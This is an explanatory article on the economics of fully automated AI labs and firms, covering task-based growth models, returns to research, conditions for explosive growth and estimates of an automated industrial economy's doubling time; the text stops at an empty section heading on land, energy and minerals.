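# Economic effects of fully automated AI labs and firms: growth, returns to capital and the labour share

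## Growth, income shares and what full automation means

The economics of full automation studies what happens to output, wages and the return on capital when machines can do all the work in part or all of the economy. Most of the attention goes to AI labs whose research no longer needs people and firms that run without staff. The models come mainly from growth theory, the branch of economics concerned with why incomes rise over decades, and their predictions differ widely. In some, growth accelerates until output in the model becomes infinite within a few years or decades. In others, half a century of AI raises growth from about 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent. Economists also disagree about how much of the gain would reach workers.

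### Automated labs and automated firms

A fully automated AI lab is one where AI does every task of developing the next AI, without needing human input. These tasks go well beyond writing code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides them into coming up with research ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) adds management, and defines the handover as complete once AI agents develop their successors "without any human direction, execution, review, or authorization". By that definition, a lab where a committee must still approve each big training run is not fully automated, even if its staff write almost no code.

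In a fully automated firm, machines do all the work, including management, though people or institutions may still own the firm and collect the profits. A factory with no workers on the floor is not fully automated if it still has a human chief executive and sales team. Labs and ordinary firms may automate at different times. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) treats the two separately because automating production lets machines make more machines, while automating research lets them make better ones.

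AI may be able to do a task without being used for it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call research automatable when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A lab could meet that definition and still employ people for years, because of regulation or slow organisational change. Chan and colleagues therefore propose measuring ability and use separately, with tests of ability for what AI could do, and staff time, headcount and capital's share of research spending for what it does in practice.

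A lab can automate a great many tasks and still be well short of full automation. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the codebase of Anthropic, the company that makes it. By November the figure was above 90 percent, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Yet in August Claude led only 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February, and people still set the higher-level directions and made the consequential go/no-go decisions.

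The automated share f, the fraction of tasks that AI performs, also doesn't measure how well AI performs them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can do from the research it delivers per unit of compute (computing hardware and its running time). Benjamin Jones (2025) makes a similar distinction and adds the strength of bottlenecks as a separate quantity. Two labs with f at 90 percent could therefore progress at very different speeds.

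### Output and the two regularities

Output is the value of what an economy produces in a year. Economists explain it with two main inputs, labour (people's work) and capital (machines, buildings, software, computers), plus a remainder called total factor productivity, or TFP. TFP growth is the output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain, and over the long run better technology supplies most of it. A common form of the relationship is

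Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of TFP. In a competitive economy α is also the share of income that goes to capital's owners. Suppose α is one third, the workforce is constant, TFP grows 1.33 percent a year and capital keeps pace with output. Output then grows 2 percent a year: 1.33 points from TFP and 0.67 from the extra capital.

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that, over the long run, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate and labour's share of output stays roughly constant. These regularities, known as the Kaldor facts, have been central to growth theory ever since. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, which doubles income about every 35 years. Trammell and Korinek use an example in which 33 percent of income goes to capital and 5 percent to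 land and other natural resources, leaving about 62 percent for labour.

In Trammell and Korinek's explanation of this stability, capital and labour are currently complements, so adding machines without making workers more effective soon leads to a shortage of workers. Capital accumulates as output grows but the number of people does not, so the profitable inventions tend to be those that make labour more productive. Capital and effective labour then grow together, and their shares hold steady. AI that could replace workers generally would remove the shortage on which this balance depends. The pattern has broken before, since world growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution.

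### The task model

To say what automation does to growth and shares, economists mostly use a task model, in which output comes from many tasks and either labour or capital does each of them. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998. In the simplified form that Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give, output is a product of tasks,

Y = A X₁^α₁ X₂^α₂ … Xₙ^αₙ

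with exponents that add up to one. A unit of labour produces a unit of any task that nobody has automated, and a unit of capital produces a unit of any task that somebody has. Add up the tasks and the formula collapses into the earlier one, Y = A K^α L^(1−α), except that α now has a meaning: it is the combined weight of the automated tasks. Long-run growth in output per worker is g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. The division by 1−α is there because higher output pays for more capital, which raises output again.

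If g is 1.33 percent, annual growth is 2 percent when α is one third, 4 percent when α is two thirds and about 13 percent when α is 0.9. Capital's share of income also rises with α. But Aghion and colleagues point out that automation has been under way since the Industrial Revolution, and the Kaldor facts show no such rise in either growth or capital's share.

There are two well-known repairs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 model, which Trammell and Korinek review, lets technology create new tasks for people while it automates old ones. Web development and data science are recent examples. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this can go on indefinitely, because people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too. Aghion and colleagues instead make tasks harder to substitute for one another, so that a task's share of spending shrinks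 when it gets very cheap. Farming's share of GDP, for example, fell as its productivity rose fast.

In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a firm automates a task whenever capital can do it at a lower cost per unit than labour. If a robot costs $10 an hour and handles 5 parcels, while a worker costs $30 an hour and handles 12, each parcel costs $2.00 with the robot and $2.50 with the worker, so the firm uses the robot. At the moment of switching, the two costs are equal, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, as productivity at the task starts to improve at the pace of machines rather than workers.

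### How easily one task replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take two equally important tasks, where machines do task 1 and a fixed group of workers does task 2. For σ other than one, output is

Y = (½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

and at σ = 1 it is the square root of X₁ times X₂. Both tasks start at 1, so output starts at 1 and each task earns half of all income. Now let machines get better while task 2 stays where it is.

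| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when task 1 rises 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Output when task 1 rises 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Output as task 1 rises without limit | 2 | no limit | no limit |
| Workers' share of income at 100-fold | 99% | 50% | 9% |

When σ is below one, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5, even infinite machine output only doubles total output, because the human task is a weak link, the literature's term for an essential task that improves slowly and so limits everything else. Nearly all the income then goes to the workers who do that task, because it is scarce. When σ is above one, machines can make up for the missing work, so total output keeps rising with machine output and the workers' share shrinks. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one, but how far below is disputed.

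This σ applies between tasks. Within a single automatable task, machines can replace workers directly, which is why the last few tasks matter so much. Trammell and Korinek use a version of the model in which all tasks count equally and workers move to whichever tasks remain. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited capital, output is at most 1/(1−f)² times what the same workers could produce without machines. That is 4 times when f is 50 percent and 100 times when f is 90 percent. The limit disappears only when f reaches 100 percent. Capital and labour then become perfect substitutes, and output can grow as fast as machines can build more machines.

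### Where new technology comes from

So far technology has simply improved at a given rate. The ideas production function describes how fast it improves:

dS/dt = L^λ S^(1−β)

S is the level of technology and L is now research effort only. The exponent λ reflects how well research divides into parallel work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ = 0.5. According to an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, λ should not be treated as a constant, because no field could keep doubling its researchers indefinitely and get the same proportional benefit each time. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

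Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ / S^β. If β is positive and the number of researchers is fixed, growth slows as S rises. To keep growth constant, research effort has to grow β/λ times as fast as technology. The inverse of that ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research. If r is one half, for example, technology growth of 2 percent a year requires research effort to grow 4 percent a year, which means doubling the number of researchers roughly every 18 years.

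*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) splits growth into the number of researchers times the productivity of each. By the time of the paper, US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen 41-fold, so growth in total factor productivity was somewhat lower. Sustaining Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The research figure for the whole economy is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing research spending by the going wage for graduates, but only an enormous error would overturn a trend of that size.

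Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r for AI as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, which comes to the same ratio when research effort grows steadily. Their toy example shows why r = 1 is the threshold. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many would fit into 8 months.

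In the equation, this means research effort grows in proportion to S. The growth rate becomes S^(λ−β), which rises as technology improves whenever λ exceeds β (r exceeds one). Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as people or compute. Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising so that the equations reach infinity in finite time. In practice, explosive growth would last until some limit took hold, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits. Estimates of r vary widely across technologies.

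### Wages when the labour share falls

Workers' total income is the labour share times output. Divide by the number of workers and

average wage = labour share × output per worker.

The average wage is, by definition, output per worker multiplied by the labour share. Suppose output is $100,000 per worker and the labour share is 60 percent, so the average wage is $60,000. If the labour share then falls to 6 percent, a tenfold rise in output per worker, to $1 million, leaves the average wage at $60,000, and a twentyfold rise doubles it to $120,000. In the tenfold case, the average wage is unchanged, but the income of capital and land owners rises from $40,000 to $940,000 per worker.

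Timing matters as much as the end point. Output takes about 116 years to grow tenfold at 2 percent a year and 24 years at 10 percent. If the labour share fell to 6 percent within a decade while growth stayed at 2 percent, the average wage would be about $7,300. In the two-task example with σ = 2, by contrast, the workers' share falls from 50 percent to 9 percent, but their pay rises by a factor of five and a half because output grows thirtyfold. With σ = 0.5, they receive 99 percent of income and their pay rises less than fourfold. All these pay figures are averages over people in work, so they leave out anyone who has lost a job, and a few very large salaries can raise them.

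By definition, the return on capital, R, equals the capital share of income times output per unit of capital. If capital is worth three years of output, a capital share of one third gives an R of about 11 percent a year before depreciation, and a share of 95 percent gives about 32 percent. If capital then grows faster than output, R falls even though the capital share stays high.

### The positions

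*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the faster growth projections. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. Trammell and Korinek think automating production would be enough to accelerate growth dramatically, even if technology kept advancing at its old pace. Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate slowly because of weak links, reaching 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. Acemoglu considers only the next decade and estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

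Trammell and Korinek expect the labour share of income to fall towards zero once machines can replace labour throughout production, though probably not if only research is automated. They leave open whether wages would rise or fall. An opposing view is that workers would keep a large share, either because people would still do essential tasks that become scarce, or because customers would still want a person for things like childcare, sport and religious services.

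## The case that automating AI research makes growth explode

In the mid-1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and notes that many people have questioned it since.

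The argument has a gap, because diminishing returns alone can stop a self-improving process. A machine that can build a better machine may not be able to build a much better one. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent more capable than itself, the next gain is 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, as Good expected, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more capable than the first.

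Aghion, Jones and Jones reduce the question to one equation, in which a machine of capability A improves itself at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

This is the ideas production function for a machine that does all its own research, with φ equal to λ − β. Growth speeds up only if φ is positive, which is equivalent to r > 1. In that case, A reaches infinity after 1/(φg) years, where g is the initial growth rate. Writers on the subject call this a singularity. With φ at one half, it takes 100 years if A initially grows 2 percent a year and 4 years if A initially grows 50 percent a year, and each doubling of A takes about 70 percent as long as the last.

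### From better ideas to infinite output

The feedback loop is longer in a whole economy than in a single machine: better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and more machines produce better technology. In Aghion and colleagues' model, capital K does the research, so technology A improves at the rate dA/dt = K A^φ, and a fixed share of output is invested in capital. If machines do every research task and φ is positive, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if people still make all the goods. Automating production while technology advances at its old pace gives a milder explosion, in which the growth rate keeps rising but output is finite at every date.

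The research loop is strong because any number of people can use one idea at once. A design that raises one factory's output by 10 percent can do the same for a thousand factories without further research, so doubling both the inputs and the ideas more than doubles output. Economies have always had these increasing returns. But as long as people do the research, the number of people limits how much growth the returns can produce, and an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and train scientists.

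Research doesn't have to be fully automated for this to happen if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is one. Write f for the automated share of research tasks and α for the automated share of production tasks. When output is proportional to technology and research divides perfectly into parallel work, Aghion and colleagues' condition for a singularity becomes

f·r / (1−α) > 1

If machines do half the tasks in both research and production and r is 2, the left side is 2 and growth explodes. In the formula, a 1 percent increase in capital raises research effort by f percent, which raises technology by f·r percent, which raises output, and therefore capital, by f·r/(1−α) percent. If that is more than 1 percent, the next increase is larger still.

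Philip Trammell found and repaired an error in the published proof of this condition. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, then posted a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced in December 2025. The condition still holds, and it still doesn't depend on depreciation, because depreciation rises only in proportion to the stock of machines and the feedback eventually outgrows it.

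With σ below one, partial automation of research no longer produces a singularity. If machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, growth settles at a higher but steady rate, as the same number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

Measured returns to research also look too low for this loop to explode by itself. For technology in general, Davidson and colleagues use an r of 0.32, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. They put labour's share of income, 1−α, at 0.6. Even if machines did every research task in the economy, the left side of the condition would be 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would accelerate the transformation but might not produce it by itself.

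Aghion and colleagues think AI might raise r in one respect. Scientists now spend years learning what others have already found, and a machine could absorb far more of it than any person. But a better searcher doesn't help much if good ideas are themselves running out. AI might solve the problem with the fishermen, they write, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". They also describe an incentive problem that arises if machines do the first step of each invention and people must do the second. When inventions follow one another fast enough, each is obsolete almost at once, so nobody earns enough from the human step to pay for it, and growth tapers off.

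### Why AI research is different

AI research differs from most other research in that its product can do more research. Better AI software can work on software, chips and drugs. But an explosion in machine intelligence would not automatically make output explode. Aghion and colleagues point out that if physical tasks are essential, even unlimited intelligence may do little to raise production directly. It would have to do so by speeding up the invention of physical technology.

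Davidson and colleagues therefore model AI research together with the rest of the economy. One sector makes final goods, which people consume and firms invest. Three others do research, one on AI software, one on computing hardware, and one on general technology for everything else. The stock of AI workers, meaning the amount of human-equivalent work that the economy's computers can do, connects the four sectors. This stock is the product of three things: how much the economy has invested in chips, how much computing each dollar of chips provides, and how much work the software gets out of each unit of computing.

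AI computing power and software efficiency have been growing fast. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. It also cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, equivalent to a threefold improvement in software each year.

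Since every sector draws on the same AI workforce, an advance in one helps the others. Better software provides more AI workers to design chips, and better chips provide more AI workers to write software. There is also an economic loop, because AI workers raise output and some of the extra output pays for more chips. We can measure the combined strength of these effects by tracing how much further growth in the AI workforce results from an initial 1 percent increase.

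- In final goods, AI does a share fY of the tasks that workers used to do, so effective labour rises by fY percent. Once investment in ordinary machinery has caught up, output is also fY percent higher, and so is spending on chips.
- In software research, effort rises by fS percent. Every doubling of effort gives rS doublings of software, so software improves by fS·rS percent.
- Hardware improves in the same way, by fH·rH percent.
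- In general research, effort rises by fA percent and productivity by fA·rA percent. The extra output pays for machinery that raises output again, which brings the total gain to fA·rA/(1−α) percent. Spending on chips rises by that much too.

Small percentage changes in a product add up, so the AI workforce grows by the sum of these four amounts in the next round. Growth is explosive when the sum is more than the 1 percent that started it:

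fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

If the sum is 0.5, an initial 1 percent increase leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25, and the process fades after adding about 2 percent in all. If the sum is 1.2, the increases grow from 1 percent to 1.2, then 1.44, and so on without end. The r terms capture the diminishing returns missing from Good's argument, and a low r can keep the sum below one. Aghion and colleagues' condition uses only the last term. Davidson and colleagues add the other three, which exist because AI workers can make goods and can also increase their own number.

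### How little automation it takes

Davidson and colleagues take their values for the returns to research from historical data. They set rS at about 1, rH at 5 and rA at 0.32, and they use a labour share of 0.6.

| Sector | Gain from doubling research effort | Weight in the sum | Automated share needed if no other sector automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goods | – | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 2-fold | 1 | 100% |
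| Hardware research | 32-fold | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 1.25-fold | 0.53 | not enough even at 100% |

The weights add up to 7.53, so if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the weighted sum passes one when that share reaches about 13 percent. If only software and hardware research are automated, the share needed is 17 percent of the tasks in each. If only hardware research is automated, it is 20 percent. Automating all of software research and nothing else brings the sum to exactly one, so a fully automated AI lab in an economy with no other automation would be a borderline case, and even a little automation elsewhere would push the sum above one.

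Hardware matters most because chip research has produced such large improvements for the effort put in. The research effort behind Moore's Law rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 20 times. Each doubling of effort thus went with about five doublings of the technology. Automating one task in hardware research therefore adds as much to the sum as automating five in final goods or nine in general research.

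Chips are less certain to keep improving like this. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also starts from an r of about 5 for hardware. Forethought reduces this to 3 because researchers' thinking is perhaps 60 percent of what goes into hardware research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips allow smarter AI researchers as well as more of them. It then lowers the estimate to about 4 to account for easy discoveries running out. It lowers it slightly more because many experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but still expects r to be comfortably above 1.

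The 13 percent threshold would be higher if the return to hardware research, rH, were lower than assumed. It would be 15 percent with rH at 4 and 28 percent with rH at 1. If hardware research yielded nothing, AI would have to do about 40 percent of the tasks in every other sector, which is still well below full automation. The return to software research, rS, has much less effect. Any value between 0.5 and 2 keeps the uniform threshold between 12 and 14 percent.

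Each further step of automation raises growth by more as the economy nears the threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, and automating another 5 percentage points would let it rise without limit. The effect grows because the rounds of feedback add up to 1/(1−s) times the original push, where s is the sum in the condition. That multiplier is 2 when s is 0.5 and 10 when s is 0.9. An economy could therefore be most of the way to the threshold and still have growth that is high but not explosive.

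### How soon growth would explode

Even after an economy crosses the threshold, growth may take many decades to explode if the sum is only just above one. Davidson and colleagues estimate the timing by simulating an economy whose AI sector matches recent trends. In their simulation, the singularity comes after about 16 years when AI does 15 percent of tasks in every sector, and after about 9 years when it does 20 percent. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, the singularity comes after about 6 years.

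The six-year case is the closest to a fully automated AI lab in an economy that has otherwise changed little. Its sum is 1.33, of which software contributes 1 and hardware 0.25. The economy with 20 percent automation everywhere takes longer, even though its sum is higher, at 1.51. This is probably because software already improves about threefold a year, so a feedback loop within software research runs faster than one that passes through the whole economy.

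The same case depends much more on rS than the 13 percent threshold does. If rS is below about 0.67 and the other values are unchanged, the sum stays below one and no singularity follows. Eth and Davidson consider values from 0.5 to 2 reasonable for today, so the lower end of their range would rule out a singularity.

Several assumptions make the simulated explosion faster than a real one would be. Automation jumps to its final level at once, whereas labs and firms would adopt it over years. The simulated economy also invests an implausibly large share of its output, which speeds up the accumulation of chips. The equations also leave out the time it takes to build chip factories and power stations. Slower adoption and lower investment would delay the singularity but not prevent it, because the condition for a singularity doesn't depend on either.

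The choice of σ = 1 matters more, because it affects whether growth explodes as well as when. At that value, growth can explode with AI doing 13 percent of the tasks and humans doing the other 87 percent. If σ is below one, the human tasks become bottlenecks, and growth eventually slows unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but find that sufficiently fast automation can overcome them. They call their result "a statement about possibility", which fairly describes the 13 percent figure. It shows how strong the feedback is when human tasks don't limit growth, and shouldn't be read as a forecast of when the economy will take off.

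### The odds that AI progress accelerates

Forethought asks the narrower question of whether each advance will come sooner than the last once AI does all the work of improving AI. An advance here means something like OpenAI's early language-model upgrades from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Forethought gives rough odds for each of three feedback loops, leaving aside regulation and any decision to slow down.

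In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the ways of using a finished model. Forethought puts r at around 1, possibly slightly higher, and gives about a 50 percent chance that this loop alone would produce acceleration. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of chip designers such as Nvidia, chip manufacturers such as TSMC, and equipment makers such as ASML. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration there at about 65 percent.

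The chip production loop has the most demanding requirement, since it needs software as well as robots and other machines that can do all the physical work of making chips, including building the factories. Forethought also gives it the highest odds of acceleration, about 80 percent. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r starts at 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

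When loops operate together, their r values add, much as the terms do in Davidson and colleagues' condition. Forethought estimates a 75 percent chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and 90 percent from all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be higher, about 83 percent for two and 97 percent for three. Forethought's lower estimates make sense because the loops share weaknesses. If extra intelligence doesn't help research much, for example because progress is limited by how fast experiments can be run, all three loops will be weaker.

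Population growth is one historical case of a loop with r above one. For most of the last two thousand years, more people meant more food and more inventors, so population growth sped up. By Forethought's figures, the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Forethought expects AI progress to follow a similar S-curve, speeding up until the easy gains run out or physical limits come close, then levelling off. Even if r is above one today, it is unclear how far AI would get before r falls below one.

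Forethought's odds are judgements made in March 2025. They do not independently support the later model, because one of its authors, Tom Davidson, works at Forethought, and Forethought's note drew on mathematical work by two others, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. The two pieces also measure different things, since a rapid series of better AI models would meet Forethought's definition of acceleration even if GDP hardly moved.

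### Steady growth before a sudden change

*The Third Great Transition* (Galor, 2026) offers an explanation for why productivity growth in the wider economy has not risen even though AI is improving quickly. In this account, growth really is stable, but only temporarily. The theory concerns the point at which AI becomes able to innovate on its own, which would be the third great change in how economies grow, after the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions.

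Before that point, AI helps with innovation but people still drive it. As AI advances relative to the technological frontier, further advances bring diminishing returns, which keeps AI capability and technological knowledge growing at the same rate. Productivity growth can then stay constant for a long time, but AI capability keeps rising and eventually passes what Galor calls the cognitive threshold. AI then innovates autonomously and improves itself, and the old steady growth path no longer exists. The economy moves either to a new steady path with much faster growth or to growth that accelerates for ever.

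The first of these outcomes shows that autonomous innovation need not be explosive. Whether it is explosive depends, as with Good's machine, on how much each improvement helps with the next. In Davidson and colleagues' model, partial automation raises growth, so growth should pick up somewhat before an economy reaches the threshold. In Galor's account, productivity growth can look normal right up to the change. Today's steady growth is therefore only weak evidence against an explosion, but it isn't evidence for one either, since an economy with no such threshold ahead would look the same.

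## The case that automated production is enough

Growth could also rise sharply even if research doesn't speed up. If machines can do every job in a mine, a steel mill and a machine factory, they can build more machines, which can build still more, and the number of people no longer limits how fast output grows. This argument doesn't require AI smarter than people or, in its simplest form, any new technology once the machines exist.

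### Why extra machines usually stop paying

A building firm with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth excavator and almost nothing from its eleventh. Whole economies also get diminishing returns when they add capital without adding workers. In the formula Y = A K^α L^(1−α), with α at one third and a fixed workforce, doubling capital raises output by only 26 percent, but twice as much capital wears out each year.

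Suppose an economy saves 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital a year to depreciation, and starts with capital worth three years of output. If technology does not improve, capital grows until it is worth four years of output. All saving then goes to replacing worn-out capital, so growth stops, with output about 15 percent higher than at the start.

If machines can do every task, a new machine doesn't need a worker, and doubling the machines doubles output:

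Y = A K

Here A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. Economists call this the AK model. Each year the economy adds sY to its capital, where s is the share of output saved, and loses δK to depreciation. Capital and output therefore both grow at the rate

g = sA − δ

K doesn't appear in this formula, so growth doesn't slow down as machines pile up. How fast it is depends on the numbers.

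| Output per unit of capital (A) | Share saved (s) | Depreciation (δ) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 20% | 5% | 1.7% | 42 years |
| 1/3 | 80% | 10% | 17% | 4 years |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 7 years |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 70% | 1 year |

The first row uses figures close to today's, and its growth is below 2 percent. Taking workers out of the formula therefore isn't enough to make growth fast. An automated economy must also get more output from its capital, reinvest more of that output, or both. Better technology would raise the output from capital slowly. If A rose by 1.33 percent a year, the economy in the first row would grow by 3 percent a year at the start and by nearly 10 percent after 52 years, when A had doubled.

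### Automating production compared with automating research

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone has these large effects on growth and the labour share under almost any standard assumptions. One reason they give is that once machines can replace workers, inventors would shift from making workers more productive to improving the machines, because that pays more, and A would rise faster.

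Automation doesn't require cheap robots, either. If machines can do all work at some price, rising wages eventually make them worth buying, but this may take a long time. If a machine that replaced one worker cost $1 million a year and the worker cost $60,000, wages growing at 2 percent a year would take about 140 years to close the gap.

Consumption might also lag behind fast growth in the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines build machines unaided but people still help make consumer goods. If capital's share in those goods is one third and σ is one, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines. If σ is below one, consumption can't grow faster than workers' own productivity for long.

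Automating research alone has a less certain effect, because production still runs short of workers. Using a return to research r of one third, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would raise long-run growth from a third of the workforce's growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year if the workforce grows 1 percent a year. There could be a burst of progress first. If AI software matched the brain's estimated efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The burst might also lead to machines that automate production, so research could transform the economy indirectly.

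### An estimate from US industry data

The AK formula treats all capital as one kind of good, so it doesn't show what A would be in an economy run by robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the growth rate from 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder concludes that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year with existing production methods.

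His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, sets out the calculation. The tables give the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output. Other government data give the machines and buildings it needs and how fast they wear out. Binder then replaces the workers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the physical work of about four employees, and a $425,000 server, with its share of the data centre, does the thinking of about 130. Finally, he assumes that the economy reinvests everything and finds the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate g:

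x = Mx + Dx + gBx

The left side, x, lists what each industry produces. On the right, Mx is what industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital needed for growth. With only one industry, the equation becomes g = (1−M)/B − δ, which is the AK formula with a saving rate of 100%.

In the resulting economy, construction makes up 20 percent of output, up from about 5 percent today, and machinery makes up 17 percent, up from 1 percent. The table shows the doubling time as Binder adds the costs one at a time.

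| Included in the estimate | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Output thus doubles every year if factories run day and night and people consume almost nothing. Allowing for consumption, growth falls to about 26 to 38 percent a year, still more than ten times today's rate. These figures are for physical output, which in this economy is mostly machinery and metal. Binder doesn't convert them into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person.

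The estimate may be too low in one respect, because today's factories use expensive machinery to save on expensive workers. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery. If robot labour were cheap, the older design would be the better choice. Such changes, and dropping offices and other things that only human workers need, reduce his central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months, before accounting for consumption.

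### The weakest assumptions

Even if robots and the computing to replace workers cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row of the table rises only to 2.1 years, or 1.5 with plants running around the clock. A bigger uncertainty is whether robots could do all the work at any price. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because such jobs already demand spatial reasoning and quick reactions. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with the industry tables. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

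Binder also considers what happens if people must still do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other tasks could move to those that remain, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. That would take just over four doublings, by which time he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks. The limit would be higher than 20-fold if machines could make up for some of the missing work, and lower if some workers couldn't retrain.

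Advanced chips are another weak point. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip factories, with their long lead times and complex equipment, might hold everything else back. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital required, but he acknowledged that he had not studied it in detail and that the problem could be hidden inside a broader industry category.

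### Starting from today's economy

The US has plenty of shops and houses but few of the factories that make machine tools, so it couldn't begin growing at the maximum rate. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the transition would take, using the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a measure of the economy's size. If people save half of all output, new capital takes six months to come into use, and plants run around the clock, the first doubling takes 4.3 years (about 17 percent growth a year) and the second takes another 2.3 (about 35 percent). With 30 percent saved and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

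Construction delays do more damage the faster an economy grows. In a simple version without depreciation, growth with a delay of τ years satisfies

g = A e^(−gτ)

If A is 0.8, growth is 80 percent a year without a delay, 59 percent with a six-month delay and 38 percent with a two-year delay. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years to build. Binder assumes that robot crews working day and night could build one in three to six months.

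In his model, the number of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years and hundreds of millions by the eighth. He checks the early years against an estimate by Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, that factories could be making 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. A more sceptical participant in Asterisk's discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 100 million to a billion robots 10 to 20 years after a fully capable prototype. Even that slower schedule would transform the economy within a generation of the prototype.

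### Land, energy and minerals

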